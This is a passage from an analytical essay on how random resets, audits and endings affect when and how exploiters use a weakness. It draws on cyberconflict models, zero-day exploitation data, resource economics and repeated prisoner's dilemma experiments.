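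The objection about independence is a good one, and Axelrod and Iliev had already conceded part of it by excluding stakes that depend on earlier ones. Axelrod had also noted in 1979 that a threshold is not always the best rule in a broader class of models. The difference over losses is smaller, since Axelrod and Iliev say that the gain from an attack should account for indirect harm, such as a broken norm.

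Paulson and Griffin replace the stakes with a gain G(t) that depends on the date, and add a loss L(t), a negative number that the attacker suffers in each period after discovery. An attack at time τ is then worth

V(τ) = (wP)^τ G(τ) + Σ_{t>τ} w^t [S^(t−τ) E[G(t)] + (1 − S^(t−τ)) E[L(t)]]

The first term is the gain at the moment of attack, and the sum adds the expected gains while the attack stays hidden and the expected losses after it is discovered. Paulson and Griffin prove that if gains and losses stay constant or shrink at a steady rate, the attacker should attack immediately or not at all.

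Their formula is incomplete because it multiplies only the first gain by persistence. If the defender has closed the weakness before time τ, the attacker should receive none of the later gains or losses either. The now-or-never rule still holds after this correction if gains and losses are constant. Multiplying every term by the chance that the weakness lasts until τ makes the whole value (wP)^τ V(0). If V(0) is positive, waiting only reduces this value, and if V(0) is negative, the attacker does best to stay away. A blind reset cannot make this attacker strike sooner, since he has either struck already or decided not to.

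In a second version, the gain rises or falls by a fixed amount each period. Paulson and Griffin simulated 10,000 such paths of ten periods each and looked for the best date to attack on each. When the amount was 5, the best date was usually the last one, but when it was 50, the best date was usually around the first period. They conclude that uncertainty about future gains favours attacking early. However, they chose each date after seeing the whole path, which no attacker can do. The simulation shows when the best date tends to fall, but an attacker who sees the gains only as they arise would need a different calculation to decide whether to wait.

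They then give their own explanation of the same four cases. Early use is again best for Stuxnet, with a persistence of 0.2 and a stealth of 0.8. With those values, the weakness was more likely to survive if it was used, which makes sense only if the worm, once inside, could outlast the repair of the flaws that let it in. For Saudi Aramco, immediate attack is best if the initial gain exceeds 5.7 in the version with varying gains, or 11.3 in the version with constant gains, against a loss of 2 per period. Iran may therefore have acted quickly because it expected large gains or, they add, because it was very uncertain about them.

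Axelrod and Iliev disagree with Paulson and Griffin about persistence, which a blind reset lowers. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that low persistence is one reason for China's routine espionage. When Paulson and Griffin cut persistence from 0.8 to 0.2 in their simulation of that case, with gains that varied little, immediate attack was still almost never best. The gap in their formula weakens this result, but the four cases can't show which view is right, because both models can accommodate them.

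### What data on software flaws reveal

If the threshold model is right, attackers who expect a flaw to be closed soon should use it at lower stakes, and so sooner after they acquire it. The available data mostly start too late to show this. Axelrod and Iliev cite an average duration of 312 days for zero-day attacks, which comes from a 2012 study by Bilge and Dumitraş. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (Bonhomme and Dulaunoy, 2026) reports that this average is based on 18 flaws and that the attacks lasted from 19 days to 30 months. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) still cites it.

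Bonhomme and Dulaunoy collected public records on 3,758 flaws that attackers had used. Only 590 had a dated patch. After removing unreliable dates, they found 59 flaws for which the first evidence of a patch came after the first evidence of an attack, with a median gap of 7.6 days. Three gaps exceeded 90 days, and the longest was 489 days. Attackers may typically have more than a week, because for 50 of the 59 flaws the gap is measured from the day a catalogue listed the flaw as exploited, and the attacks may have begun long before.

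According to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*, Google estimates that attackers exploited flaws an average of 63 days after the patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024 and seven days before it in 2025. Kutscher (2026) reports the same figure for 2025 in *M-Trends 2026*. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026) uses a different collection, the Zero Day Clock, in which the median exploited flaw of 2025 was attacked on or before the day of its disclosure. That collection contains only flaws that were eventually exploited, and rounding to whole days partly explains why the median is exactly zero.

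Attackers use many flaws earlier by this measure than they did in 2018, as the model would predict if flaws had become less persistent. But the measure counts time only from the disclosure or the patch. Two attackers who each use a flaw a week before the patch count the same, even if one had kept it for three years and the other had found it the day before. The average can also fall because a larger share of the flaws in the sample are zero-days. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy warn against averaging flaws used before a fix with flaws used afterwards, since this mixes two populations.

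*Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that attackers used 90 zero-days in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. The count includes only those that someone detected and disclosed, so it omits exploits that their owners are still saving. One group was using flaws in Oracle's business software by 9 August 2025, weeks before a patch, but the report does not give the date the group acquired them. In another case, several groups used the same flaw in the same period. An attacker who suspects that others hold his flaw should expect it to close sooner and, under the model, should lower his threshold, but nobody knows what these groups suspected.

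None of these measurements tests the model's prediction. A test would require knowing when an attacker acquired a flaw, which opportunities he passed up and how long he expected the flaw to last. The closest thing to a natural experiment is the disclosure of a flaw, when its holders learn that a patch is coming or has arrived. Bilge and Dumitraş found that the volume of attacks rose by up to five orders of magnitude after disclosure. The holders may have rushed to use their flaws while they could, since about 30 per cent of disclosed flaws were still unpatched after a month in a study that Axelrod and Iliev cite. But other attackers also learn of a flaw when it is disclosed, and they alone could account for the rise.

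## Slow exploitation or one quick grab

An exploiter can often choose how hard to use a weakness. The thief could go on reading the account's mail and selling what he learns, or he could use the account once to send the firm a false invoice and disappear with the payment. The invoice earns far more than a day's reading, but the firm will discover the fraud and lock him out. If resets become frequent enough, the invoice is the better choice, so more frequent resets can change how fast he exploits the weakness as well as how long.

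### When the grab is worth more

Suppose the firm makes no audits. Quiet reading earns v a day until a blind reset comes, at hazard rate λ, or until somebody notices the reading, at hazard rate d. It is therefore worth v/(r + λ + d). The grab pays a lump sum M immediately and nothing afterwards. The thief prefers it if

M > v / (r + λ + d)

Suppose reading earns v = 1 dollar a day, the grab earns M = 60 dollars, and r and d are close to zero. Reading is then worth one dollar for each day of the mean reset time, so the thief switches to the grab once that time falls below 60 days.

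| Mean reset time | What the thief does | Firm's loss if a grab costs it 60 dollars | Firm's loss if a grab costs it 200 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 180 days | Reads quietly | 180 | 180 |
| 90 days | Reads quietly | 90 | 90 |
| 45 days | Grabs | 60 | 200 |
| 7 days | Grabs | 60 | 200 |

If a firm cuts its mean reset time from 90 days to 45 and loses exactly what the thief gains, its loss from each break-in falls from 90 dollars to 60, not to the 45 it might expect. If the fraud also interrupts its work and costs it 200 dollars in all, its loss rises from 90 dollars to 200. In that case, the firm loses less per break-in with any mean reset time between 60 and 200 days than with any below 60.

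Once the thief prefers the grab, resetting more often doesn't stop him, because he acts on the day he gets in. It doesn't deter him from breaking in either. The grab is worth 60 dollars to him at any reset rate, so he will still break in if doing so costs him less than that.

The switching point also depends on how soon someone notices the quiet reading. If that takes 180 days on average, the thief switches at a mean reset time of 90 days instead of 60, because 1/90 + 1/180 = 1/60. Closer monitoring of quiet activity can therefore push him towards the grab, just as more frequent resets can. Ordinary impatience matters much less, since a discount rate of 10 per cent a year moves the switching point only from 60 to 61 days.

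Risk aversion also favours the grab, because its payoff is guaranteed. If the thief's satisfaction grows with the square root of his total takings, he switches at about 76 days. Uncertainty about the reset rate, λ, has the opposite effect. If he believes that λ follows a gamma distribution with shape parameter 2 and mean 1/45 per day, his expected window is 90 days instead of 45, so he keeps reading if he is risk-neutral.

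### At once or never

The thief might consider a compromise in which he reads for t days and then grabs if he still has access. Write ρ for r + λ + d. The plan is worth

W(t) = (v/ρ)(1 − e^(−ρt)) + M e^(−ρt)

The first term is the value of t days of reading, allowing for the chance that it ends early, and the second is the value of the later grab. Rearranging gives

W(t) = v/ρ + (M − v/ρ) e^(−ρt)

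If M is greater than v/ρ, the last term is positive and shrinks as t increases, so the thief should grab at once. If M is less than v/ρ, the last term is negative and rises toward zero as t increases, so he should never grab. If the two are equal, the date makes no difference.

With a mean reset time of 45 days, reading for 30 days and then grabbing is worth $52.70, compared with $60 for grabbing immediately. With a mean of 90 days, the same compromise is worth $68.50, compared with $90 for reading until the end. Doing nothing for a while never helps either when the stakes are constant.

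Because random resets are memoryless, a thief who still has access after 30 days faces the same choice as on the first day and has no reason to change his answer. Months of quiet reading are therefore no sign that a grab is approaching, unless something else changes. If the firm announces that it is moving from 90 days to 45, every thief already reading quietly should grab as soon as he hears.

The proof requires v, M and the hazard rate to stay constant. A thief who knew the reset date, for example, could read until the day before and then grab.

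### Rulers who expect a short reign

The economist Mancur Olson made the same comparison for dictators in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). He calls a ruler who lives off regular taxes a "stationary bandit", as opposed to a roving bandit who plunders and moves on. An autocrat who cares only about getting through the next year gains by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield that year. In the notation used here, the yearly tax is v and the asset's value is M.

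Without discounting, an asset that yields 5 per cent of its value in tax each year is worth seizing if the ruler expects to last less than 20 years. For an asset that yields 10 per cent, the limit is 10 years. A ruler whose expected time in power shrinks will therefore seize one kind of property after another rather than everything at once. Similarly, if some of a firm's accounts are more useful to an intruder than others, more frequent resets will lead some thieves to take what they can immediately while others keep reading.

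A ruler does not lose his throne by seizing one asset, unlike the thief, who loses his access over the false invoice. But the seizure frightens the ruler's other subjects, who invest less and so pay less tax later. This is one reason victims can lose more from a grab than the bandit gains. Olson describes Feng Yu-hsiang, a Chinese warlord of the 1920s who taxed his territory heavily but suppressed roving bandits. Most people there apparently much preferred him to the bandits.

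Olson also says there are almost countless historical examples of rulers who confiscated property, repudiated loans or debased the coinage, but he does not compare rulers who expected long reigns with rulers who expected short ones. A war or a financial crisis could threaten a ruler's position and also leave him desperate for money, so the examples alone do not show that a short horizon caused the confiscations.

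### When exploitation needs an investment first

So far the thief has been able to start reading without spending anything. If he needs tools first, the frequency of resets affects how much he spends on them and so how fast he exploits the account.

Suppose he spends k dollars on tools and then earns a√k dollars a day, so that each extra dollar of tools adds less than the one before. With r and d again negligible, his expected profit is

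a√k / λ − k

This is highest when √k = a/(2λ), which gives a daily flow of a²/(2λ). The pace of exploitation is therefore proportional to the mean reset time. If we choose a so that he earns 1 dollar a day when resets come every 90 days on average, he spends 45 dollars on tools. If resets come every 45 days on average, he spends 11.25 dollars and earns 50 cents a day.

When resets become twice as frequent, the thief takes half as much a day for half as long, so the firm's expected loss falls by three-quarters, from 90 dollars to 22.50. It would fall by half if the thief's daily take stayed the same, and by a third if the thief switched to the 60-dollar grab.

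This benefit disappears if the thief can make the grab without buying tools. At a mean of 90 days, reading earns him only 45 dollars after the cost of the tools, so he would rather take the 60 dollars from the grab. The firm gains from discouraging investment only if the grab also needs preparation or is not available.

The thief's choice also depends on whether he has already bought the tools. If he paid for them when resets came every 90 days, he cannot get the 45 dollars back, so he compares only the remaining flow with the grab. When the firm moves to resets every 45 days, the flow is worth 45 dollars and he takes the 60-dollar grab instead. The same rise in the hazard rate can therefore speed up exploitation already under way and slow down exploitation that has yet to begin.

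### Forests and oil under threat

Owners of natural resources face a similar choice, because a fire may destroy the resource or a government may seize it before they have used it. Reed (1984), in *The effects of the risk of fire on the optimal rotation of a forest*, studied the best age to fell trees that may burn first. If fires come at a constant hazard rate and destroy all the trees, the owner should choose the felling age as if his discount rate were higher by that rate.

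To see why, suppose that the owner replants after every felling or fire at a cost of c, and that the timber is worth G(T) at the felling age T. The bare land is then worth

J = [(r + λ)/r] × [G(T)e^(−(r + λ)T) − c] / [1 − e^(−(r + λ)T)]

The factor in front does not depend on T, and elsewhere r appears only in the sum r + λ. The best felling age is therefore the same as for an owner who faces no fires but has a discount rate of r + λ. If planting costs almost nothing and the timber's value grows with the square of its age, an owner with a discount rate of 3 per cent should fell after about 53 years if there are no fires, and after about 40 years if a fire comes once a century on average.

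The forest owner can start again after a fire because he keeps the land. A thief who could immediately steal each new password treated resets as a running expense, but a fire also destroys the trees the owner was growing. The risk of a reset can likewise hurry an exploiter who can return, if the reset would wipe out something he has been building up. The risk of fire also discourages planting. If c exceeds the discounted value of the timber at every felling age, the owner should leave the land bare. These results describe what a profit-seeking owner should do and don't show how real owners behave.

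The economist Ngo Van Long analysed the threat of nationalisation in 1975. According to *Oil at risk* (Merrill and Orlando, 2020), he argued that owners who are increasingly likely to lose a resource will raise output in the short run. His work extends a rule that Harold Hotelling published in 1931. If extraction costs nothing, an owner will leave a barrel in the ground only if he expects its price to rise at the interest rate, r, or faster. With a constant risk of nationalisation, λ, the price must rise at r + λ for him to wait. Since the total amount of oil is fixed, the price starts lower and owners sell more in the early years.

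Suppose that a 1 per cent fall in price raises sales by 2 per cent and that interest is 5 per cent a year. With no threat of nationalisation, owners extract oil at a rate of 10 per cent of the remaining stock per year. If they expect nationalisation once in 20 years on average, the rate doubles to 20 per cent. After ten years without nationalisation, 14 per cent of the oil is left instead of 37 per cent. Owners don't sell everything at once because extra sales lower the price, whereas the thief's grab pays a fixed sum.

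### Ownership risk in different countries

Bohn and Deacon (1997), in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources*, include in their model the wells, pumps and pipelines that oil production needs. The chance π that an investor loses a project in any period again works like a higher discount rate. A higher π gives owners a reason to pump faster with the equipment they have, but also to buy less for the future, which makes later pumping more expensive. If extraction needs enough equipment, the risk slows it in the long run. Bohn and Deacon credit this point to Farzin, who showed in 1984 that a higher interest rate can slow extraction. Clearing forests takes mainly ordinary labour, so the model predicts that insecure ownership speeds it up.

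Nobody can observe π directly, so Bohn and Deacon estimated it from political data. They first compared investment as a share of national output across 3,225 observations, each covering one country in one year. They allowed for economic differences such as output per worker and schooling, and measured how investment varied with the type of government and with events such as revolutions, assassinations and constitutional changes. Parliamentary democracies invested 8.5 percentage points more of their output than comparable monarchies, a difference of about half the average investment rate.

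They combined these political effects into an index of ownership security and tested whether it predicted the use of oil and forests.

| Outcome | Observations | Difference associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in security |
|---|---|---|
| Wells drilled per year | 643 | 46 per cent |
| Oil output as a share of known reserves | 687 | 25 per cent |
| Change in forest area, 1980–1985 | 71 | 2.3 percentage points |

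Countries with more secure ownership kept more of their forests but drilled more wells and pumped their known oil faster. The forest result fits the idea that insecure ownership encourages grabbing, while the oil results suggest that it discouraged investment more than it encouraged grabbing. These figures come from a working paper, but the published article, Deacon and Bohn (2000), also reports significant effects on both forests and petroleum.

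The index varies mainly between countries and changes little within them. When Bohn and Deacon allowed each country its own fixed level of drilling or oil output, the effect of security was no longer statistically significant. The main estimates therefore come from comparing stable countries with unstable ones, which may also differ in technical skill or access to credit. An index built from investment rates may also capture political conditions that encourage investment for reasons other than security of ownership, which would make it less surprising that the index predicts investment in oil wells.

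The forest result is fragile too. It is based on a single five-year change, and a method that gives less weight to extreme cases halved the estimate and made it statistically insignificant.

Bohn and Deacon also looked at oil output over time in each of 25 countries. The security of ownership had a significant effect in seven. In four of them, output was higher when ownership was more secure, but in Iran, Iraq and Oman it was higher when ownership was less secure. Those three countries had low and unusually changeable security, so producers there may have been rushing to use existing wells before losing them.

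When they replaced the index with its political components, they found that oil was extracted faster in democracies, but also in countries with more assassinations and guerrilla warfare. They suggest that the type of government indicates the risk to equipment, while violence indicates the risk to the oil itself. This would make both findings fit their model, but they proposed it after seeing the results and acknowledge that other explanations are possible.

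Merrill and Orlando's study supports the idea of a short-run rush. They examined monthly output from nine state oil monopolies in the Middle East and North Africa between 1996 and 2014. They chose state monopolies because these companies cannot easily move abroad. Each additional violent attack in a month was associated with output 0.24 to 0.27 per cent higher six to twelve months later. Attacks on the government had a larger estimated effect than attacks on the police, but the total number of people killed made no significant difference.

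More than four-fifths of the attacks in their data were in Iraq, whose highest monthly output was nearly 90 times its lowest. The main result held when they controlled for war there. However, their model uses the same time trend for all nine countries, so if Iraq's output recovered for another reason while attacks were increasing, that recovery could appear in the estimate as a response to violence. Even if the effect is real, it does not contradict Bohn and Deacon's comparison between countries, because companies can pump existing wells faster while investing less in new ones.

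### How far an owner resembles an exploiter

Like the thief, an oil company that fears nationalisation may lose its source of income at an unpredictable time. But oil sold this year cannot be sold next year, so pumping faster mostly brings the same sales forward. The thief can read mail without using it up, and a grab makes him give up gains he could otherwise have collected later. The company also pumps oil openly, whereas a grab reveals the thief.

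A government that takes over an oilfield can sell the remaining oil, but a firm that resets a password only prevents further losses. Bohn and Deacon measure how fast owners use a resource, so their results do not show whether a defender would lose less by ending exploitation sooner.

Their results are most useful for thinking about how much preparation exploitation needs. A thief whose password gives him immediate access to money is like a landowner who can start felling trees at once. An intruder who must study a company's network and write special software before he can take anything is like an oil company that has yet to drill, and he may decide not to begin if resets are frequent. Once he has written the software, he is like an oil company with working wells, and a sudden increase in resets gives him a reason to hurry.

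## Endings that depend on what the exploiter does

The password thief can lose only his access to the firm, but other people who know of a weakness earn something even if they don't exploit it. Suppose a bookkeeper notices that nobody compares the firm's payments with its orders. She earns 50,000 dollars a year if she does her job honestly, and 150,000 if she also pays herself for fake invoices. Either way, she gets nothing after the job ends. Whether she steals depends on what could end the job.

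### What an audit threatens to take away

Let u₁ be her yearly income if she is honest and u₀ her yearly income if she steals. Suppose at first that the firm never checks its books but may close her branch, at a hazard rate λ that does not depend on her conduct. Honest work is then worth u₁/(r + λ) and stealing is worth u₀/(r + λ). As in the thief's choice between two equally risky activities, λ does not affect her decision. She steals if u₀ is greater than u₁, however soon the branch is likely to close.

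Now suppose that auditors also arrive at rate α. They always find a theft and the firm then dismisses the thief, but an honest bookkeeper keeps her job. Stealing is now worth u₀/(r + λ + α), while honest work is still worth u₁/(r + λ). Honesty pays if

u₁ / (r + λ) ≥ u₀ / (r + λ + α)

which rearranges to

α ≥ (r + λ)(u₀/u₁ − 1)

With a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, no risk of closure and an income three times as high if she steals, α must be at least 0.05 × 2, or 0.1 per year, to keep her honest. That is one audit every ten years on average. At that rate, a theft would last ten years on average and bring in an extra million dollars, but she would be no better off stealing, because an honest career and a dishonest one that an audit may cut short are each worth a million dollars to her today.

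If the branch may also close at a rate of 0.5 per year, the threshold rises to 0.55 × 2, or 1.1 audits a year, so the firm must audit eleven times as often to deter the same theft. With only one audit in ten years, stealing would be worth about $231,000 to her and honest work about $91,000.

We can see why by writing the condition as

α × u₁/(r + λ) ≥ u₀ − u₁

The left side is the yearly risk of dismissal multiplied by the value of the job she would lose. The right side is what she gains by stealing for a year. The possibility of closure reduces the value of the honest job from $1,000,000 to $91,000 but leaves the gain from stealing at $100,000 a year. Dismissal no longer deters her much because she will probably lose the job within a couple of years anyway.

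A blind ending can therefore cause exploitation that would not otherwise happen. Suppose the firm audits every two years on average, and the bookkeeper is honest while her job is secure. Once the firm announces that it will close branches at random, at a rate of 0.5 per year, she starts to steal. On average, an audit or a closure stops her after a year, when the firm has lost 100,000 dollars. If she had already been stealing before the announcement, the closures would have shortened the theft.

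### Fines, other jobs and old traces

The firm can make up for the lost deterrence with a fine F that she must pay if an audit catches her. The condition becomes

α × (u₁/(r + λ) + F) ≥ u₀ − u₁

With the risk of closure at 0.5 per year, a fine of about 909,000 dollars would make one audit in ten years sufficient again, but only if she could pay it. The fine equals the amount by which the risk of closure reduced the value of her job.

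A good alternative job weakens deterrence. If she can immediately find permanent work at 25,000 dollars a year however her current job ends, dismissal costs her only half of her honest income, so the firm must audit twice as often. The threshold is then 0.2 audits a year with a secure job and 2.2 with the risk of closure.

These thresholds include only audits that would catch her, so if auditors overlook half of all thefts, the firm must send them twice as often. Detection through use, at hazard d, lowers the audit rate the firm needs, because she does better by staying honest once α + d reaches the threshold.

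The outcome also depends on whether auditors can find old traces. If they see only current thefts, a bookkeeper who has started to steal can stop and be safe. If they can also find last year's false invoices, she has no reason to stop, because she would give up 100,000 dollars a year without reducing her risk of dismissal. The threshold for keeping her honest from the start is the same in both cases as long as audits come at a constant rate.

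### Resets that leave honest income alone

Blind endings weaken deterrence only if they take away something that an honest person would have kept. Suppose the bookkeeper can approve false invoices only with a manager's stolen password. A password change at rate λ stops the thefts but leaves her in her job, which is worth u₁/r however often the firm changes its passwords. Honesty now pays if

α ≥ r(u₀/u₁ − 1)

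In this case, the reset rate doesn't affect whether audits deter the exploiter. One audit in ten years is enough to deter her, whether the firm changes its passwords every week or never. If the firm audits less often, she steals, but the resets still limit how long she can do so. The firm can therefore add resets without weakening the deterrent effect of its audits.

The outside password thief earns nothing by being honest, so u₁ is zero and no audit rate can deter him by threatening his honest income. An audit can still cut his window short, but the firm has no good relationship with him that it could threaten to end, so there is no such threat for resets to weaken.

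### Retaliation as a substitute for audits

People who deal with each other repeatedly can deter exploitation without an auditor. A merchant's trust in a supplier is a weakness that the supplier could exploit by sending bad cloth. The supplier may refrain because the merchant would retaliate, for example by never trusting him again.

Game theorists usually study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) sets each player's payoff at 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + g and the other loses ℓ. In a single round, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does.

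Let p be the probability that the game continues after each round. The chance of a blind ending, written h earlier, is 1 − p. Suppose that one player follows the "grim trigger" strategy of cooperating until somebody defects and defecting in every round after that. If the other player always cooperates, she expects

1 + p + p² + … = 1 / (1 − p)

If she defects immediately, she gets 1 + g once and nothing afterwards, because both players then defect until the game ends. Cooperation pays if 1/(1 − p) ≥ 1 + g, or

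p ≥ g / (1 + g)

The condition is equivalent to g ≤ p/(1 − p), where the left side is the immediate gain from exploitation and the right side is the value of the future cooperation it would destroy. That value is 3 if the chance of an ending after each round is 25 per cent, 1 if it is 50 per cent, and a third if it is 75 per cent. A player whose gain from defecting is g = 1 therefore has reason to cooperate only if the game is at least as likely to continue as to end. If the players also discount future payoffs by a factor δ each round, δp replaces p in the condition.

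Retaliation here is like an audit that always detects exploitation after one round. As with the bookkeeper, a higher chance of a blind ending weakens the deterrent because it shortens the relationship a cheat would lose.

### Experiments with random endings

Alvin Roth and Keith Murnighan introduced random endings into laboratory versions of this game in 1978. *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (Dal Bó, 2005) reports that their 121 subjects cooperated in the first round 19 per cent of the time when the probability of continuing was 0.105, 30 per cent at 0.5 and 36 per cent at 0.895. Murnighan and Roth tried twelve sets of payoffs in *Expecting Continued Play in Prisoner's Dilemma Games* (1983). With the same three probabilities, their subjects cooperated 18, 37 and 29 per cent of the time, so cooperation was highest at 0.5 rather than in the longest games.

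Dal Bó criticises both experiments because the subjects played against an experimenter who followed a fixed strategy instead of against each other, and because their pay did not rise in proportion to the points they won. In his own experiment, designed to avoid these problems, 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, played each other anonymously through computers and never met the same partner in more than one game. In half of the sessions, a subject rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. The probability of continuing was 0, 1/2 or 3/4, so the games lasted one, two or four rounds on average. In the other sessions, everyone knew that the games would last exactly one, two or four rounds. This comparison was needed to tell whether subjects cooperated because the game might continue or just because it was longer.

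The table shows the share of first-round choices that were cooperative. It excludes the first three games under each rule, when subjects were still learning.

| Average number of rounds | Random ending | Known last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 10% |
| 2 | 31% | 13% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |

Subjects cooperated in 46 per cent of first-round choices when the game had a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, and in 31 per cent when the chance was 50 per cent. They also cooperated less when they knew which round would be the last. In the fourth round of four-round games, 11 per cent of choices were cooperative, about the same share as in single-round games. In the fourth round of games with a 25 per cent chance of ending after each round, 35 per cent were.

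Dal Bó also tested the grim-trigger condition more directly with two sets of payoffs. Cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the probability of continuing was at least 0.54 with the first set, or at least 0.45 with the second. At a probability of 1/2, both players cooperated in 3 per cent of rounds with the first set and 19 per cent with the second. In single-round games, both players cooperated slightly less often with the second set than with the first, so the players given the second set were probably not just more cooperative people.

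Like the closure of the bookkeeper's branch, the ending in this experiment took away both the chance to exploit the partner and the gains from further cooperation. The results therefore support the claim that blind endings weaken deterrence, but they do not show what happens when a reset removes only illicit access.

### How experience changes the results

Dal Bó and Fréchette combined data from 15 papers with 2,415 subjects, who made about 157,000 choices in one-round games and games with random endings. They used the data to estimate how often people would cooperate in Roth and Murnighan's game if people could play it repeatedly with different partners. The grim-trigger condition for that game is that the probability of continuing is at least one third.

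| Chance of an ending after each round | Roth and Murnighan's result | Estimate for the first game | Estimate for the 7th game | Estimate for the 15th game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 89.5% | 19% | 49% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 30% | 55% | 49% | 50% |
| 10.5% | 36% | 62% | 69% | 81% |

In their first game, people respond only weakly to the risk of an ending. By the fifteenth, the difference between the safest and the riskiest game is 61 percentage points, though that estimate is less certain because fewer than half of the subjects played that many games. Roth and Murnighan's subjects played one game under each condition, which may be why the effect looked so small in their study.

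Two-thirds of the choices in the survey came from experiments by at least one of its two authors, but they report that the main results also hold in other people's data. In one of those experiments, *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), each subject played between 23 and 77 games. Where cooperation could not be an equilibrium, it fell to low levels as subjects gained experience.

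Random endings have not always increased cooperation. Dal Bó and Fréchette mention a study by Lugovskyy and colleagues in which people contributed no more to a common fund when the game ended at random than when they knew the last round. However, contributions fell more between the first and last rounds when the last round was known. Normann and Wallace also found no difference in average cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, but each of their subjects played only one repeated game.

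Meeting the grim-trigger condition does not guarantee cooperation. By the seventh game, 49 per cent of subjects in the survey cooperated in the first round when the condition held, compared with 14 per cent when it did not. Even with a long future, two players who expect each other to defect have no reason to do anything else. A player who thinks that her partner will use grim trigger with probability q, and will otherwise always defect, should use grim trigger herself only if

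q ≥ ℓ / [p/(1 − p) − g + ℓ]

In Roth and Murnighan's game, g and ℓ are both 0.5. The minimum q is 17 per cent when the chance of an ending after each round is 25 per cent, and rises to 50 per cent when that chance is 50 per cent. Blind endings can therefore discourage cooperation even when the grim-trigger condition holds, because a player needs more trust in her partner before she risks cooperating.

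This helps explain the large differences between experiments. In one, q had to be only about 5 per cent, and 86 per cent of subjects cooperated at the start of their seventh game. In another, which also met the grim-trigger condition, q had to be at least 80 per cent, and almost nobody cooperated. A player who cooperated with a defector in that experiment lost eight times what mutual cooperation paid.

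An experiment by Reuben and Suetens (2012), which Dal Bó and Fréchette describe, suggests that subjects cooperated mainly to protect future gains from retaliation, rather than out of kindness. Subjects could choose one action in case the current round was the last and another in case it was not. They were more likely to defect in the last round, and few cooperated in that round even when they learned that their partner had.

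### Are random endings and discounting the same to people?

In theory, a 25 per cent chance of an ending after each round has the same effect on a risk-neutral player as payoffs that shrink by 25 per cent each round. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016), in *Infinitely Repeated Games in the Laboratory*, tested whether people treat the two alike. They recruited 192 students at New York University and assigned them to one of four versions of the prisoner's dilemma:

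- **Random ending:** the game continued with probability 0.75 after each round.
- **Shrinking payoffs, then random ending:** four rounds were certain, and payoffs shrank by a quarter from one round to the next. After that, payoffs stopped shrinking and the game continued with probability 0.75 after each round.
- **Random ending in blocks:** subjects played four rounds before they learned whether the game had already ended, and only the rounds up to the ending counted.
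- **Shrinking payoffs, then one choice:** after four rounds with shrinking payoffs, each player made a single final choice. Its payoffs represented what the players would have earned by using grim trigger or by always defecting from then on.

Each student played twelve games with payoffs that allowed cooperation in equilibrium and then six with payoffs that did not. The grim-trigger condition required a probability of at least 0.29 with the first payoffs and 0.86 with the second.

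| Version | First-round cooperation when it could be an equilibrium | First-round cooperation when it could not |
|---|---|---|
| Random ending | 75% | 20% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then random ending | 53% | 25% |
| Random ending in blocks | 61% | 18% |
| Shrinking payoffs, then one choice | 68% | 18% |

Cooperation fell sharply in every version when it could no longer be an equilibrium. When it could be, subjects cooperated considerably more if the ending was purely random than if payoffs shrank before the random ending. The two versions should have been equivalent, so subjects did not treat the risk of an ending exactly like a lower value of later payoffs.

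Fréchette and Yuksel also estimated which strategies the subjects used. With a purely random ending, 14 per cent always defected, compared with 26 per cent when payoffs shrank first. Grim trigger was used by 32 per cent with the random ending and 10 per cent with shrinking payoffs. With shrinking payoffs, 18 per cent defected in the first round and then copied their partner's previous move, which almost nobody did with the purely random ending. If exploiters outside the laboratory behave similarly, impatience might lead more of them to exploit a partner at the start than an equivalent risk of an ending would.

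The experiment does not completely isolate that difference, because the game with shrinking payoffs also lasted longer, seven rounds on average instead of four. Subjects who played in blocks faced no shrinking payoffs but still cooperated less than those with the ordinary random ending, so being certain of playing four rounds, or learning about the ending late, may also have affected cooperation. Each version had only three sessions, so an unusual group of students could have influenced the averages.

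In the version with a single final choice, experienced subjects mostly ignored earlier rounds. If both players had cooperated in the first round, a subject was only 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the final choice than if the partner had defected. In the three versions with random endings, the corresponding difference in the fifth round was 62 points. Subjects could have punished a cheating partner in the final choice, but with no rounds left they rarely did.

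Fréchette and Yuksel also found that subjects with the ordinary random ending were more likely to begin by cooperating if their previous game had been long. The previous game's length should not have mattered, since subjects knew the probability of continuing and each ending was independent of the last. They behaved a little as if they were still estimating the hazard rate, like the thief who did not know how often the firm reset its passwords. The evidence for this was weak in the standard version but stronger when payoffs shrank first.

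Another possibility is that subjects don't believe the stated probabilities, since no experiment can continue forever. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that cooperation would be expected to collapse towards the end of sessions if subjects thought a game was about to be cut short, but it does not. In a separate test, Dal Bó asked subjects how long a game with a random ending would last, and 93 per cent gave the correct average or a lower figure. Subjects in his experiment therefore probably did not cooperate because they overestimated how long the game would last.

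Later work has found smaller differences between random endings and discounting. *How Long is Forever in the Laboratory* (2021) compared three ways of running an experiment in which people decide whether to accept money that is useful only if others accept it later. Two used random endings, while the third began with a fixed number of periods in which payoffs shrank. People behaved similarly in all three. This result does not contradict the gap that Fréchette and Yuksel found, because accepting money is different from resisting the temptation to exploit a partner.

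The difference may also depend on the person. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma against programmed opponents. Those who scored higher on a test of cognitive reflection, which measures whether people stop to check an intuitive answer, responded more strongly to the probability that the game would continue. Among those who scored lower, self-described patience predicted cooperation, although only the probability of continuing should have mattered. An exploiter like the lower scorers might hardly react to a change in the reset rate, even one that greatly changed his expected gain.

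## Fixed dates or random dates

A firm that changes each password about four times a year can do so exactly every 90 days, or at random times that are 90 days apart on average. The choice affects how long an intruder can expect to stay and what he does in that time. Audits can also be fixed or random, but their timing may also affect whether an insider starts to cheat at all.

### The mean window

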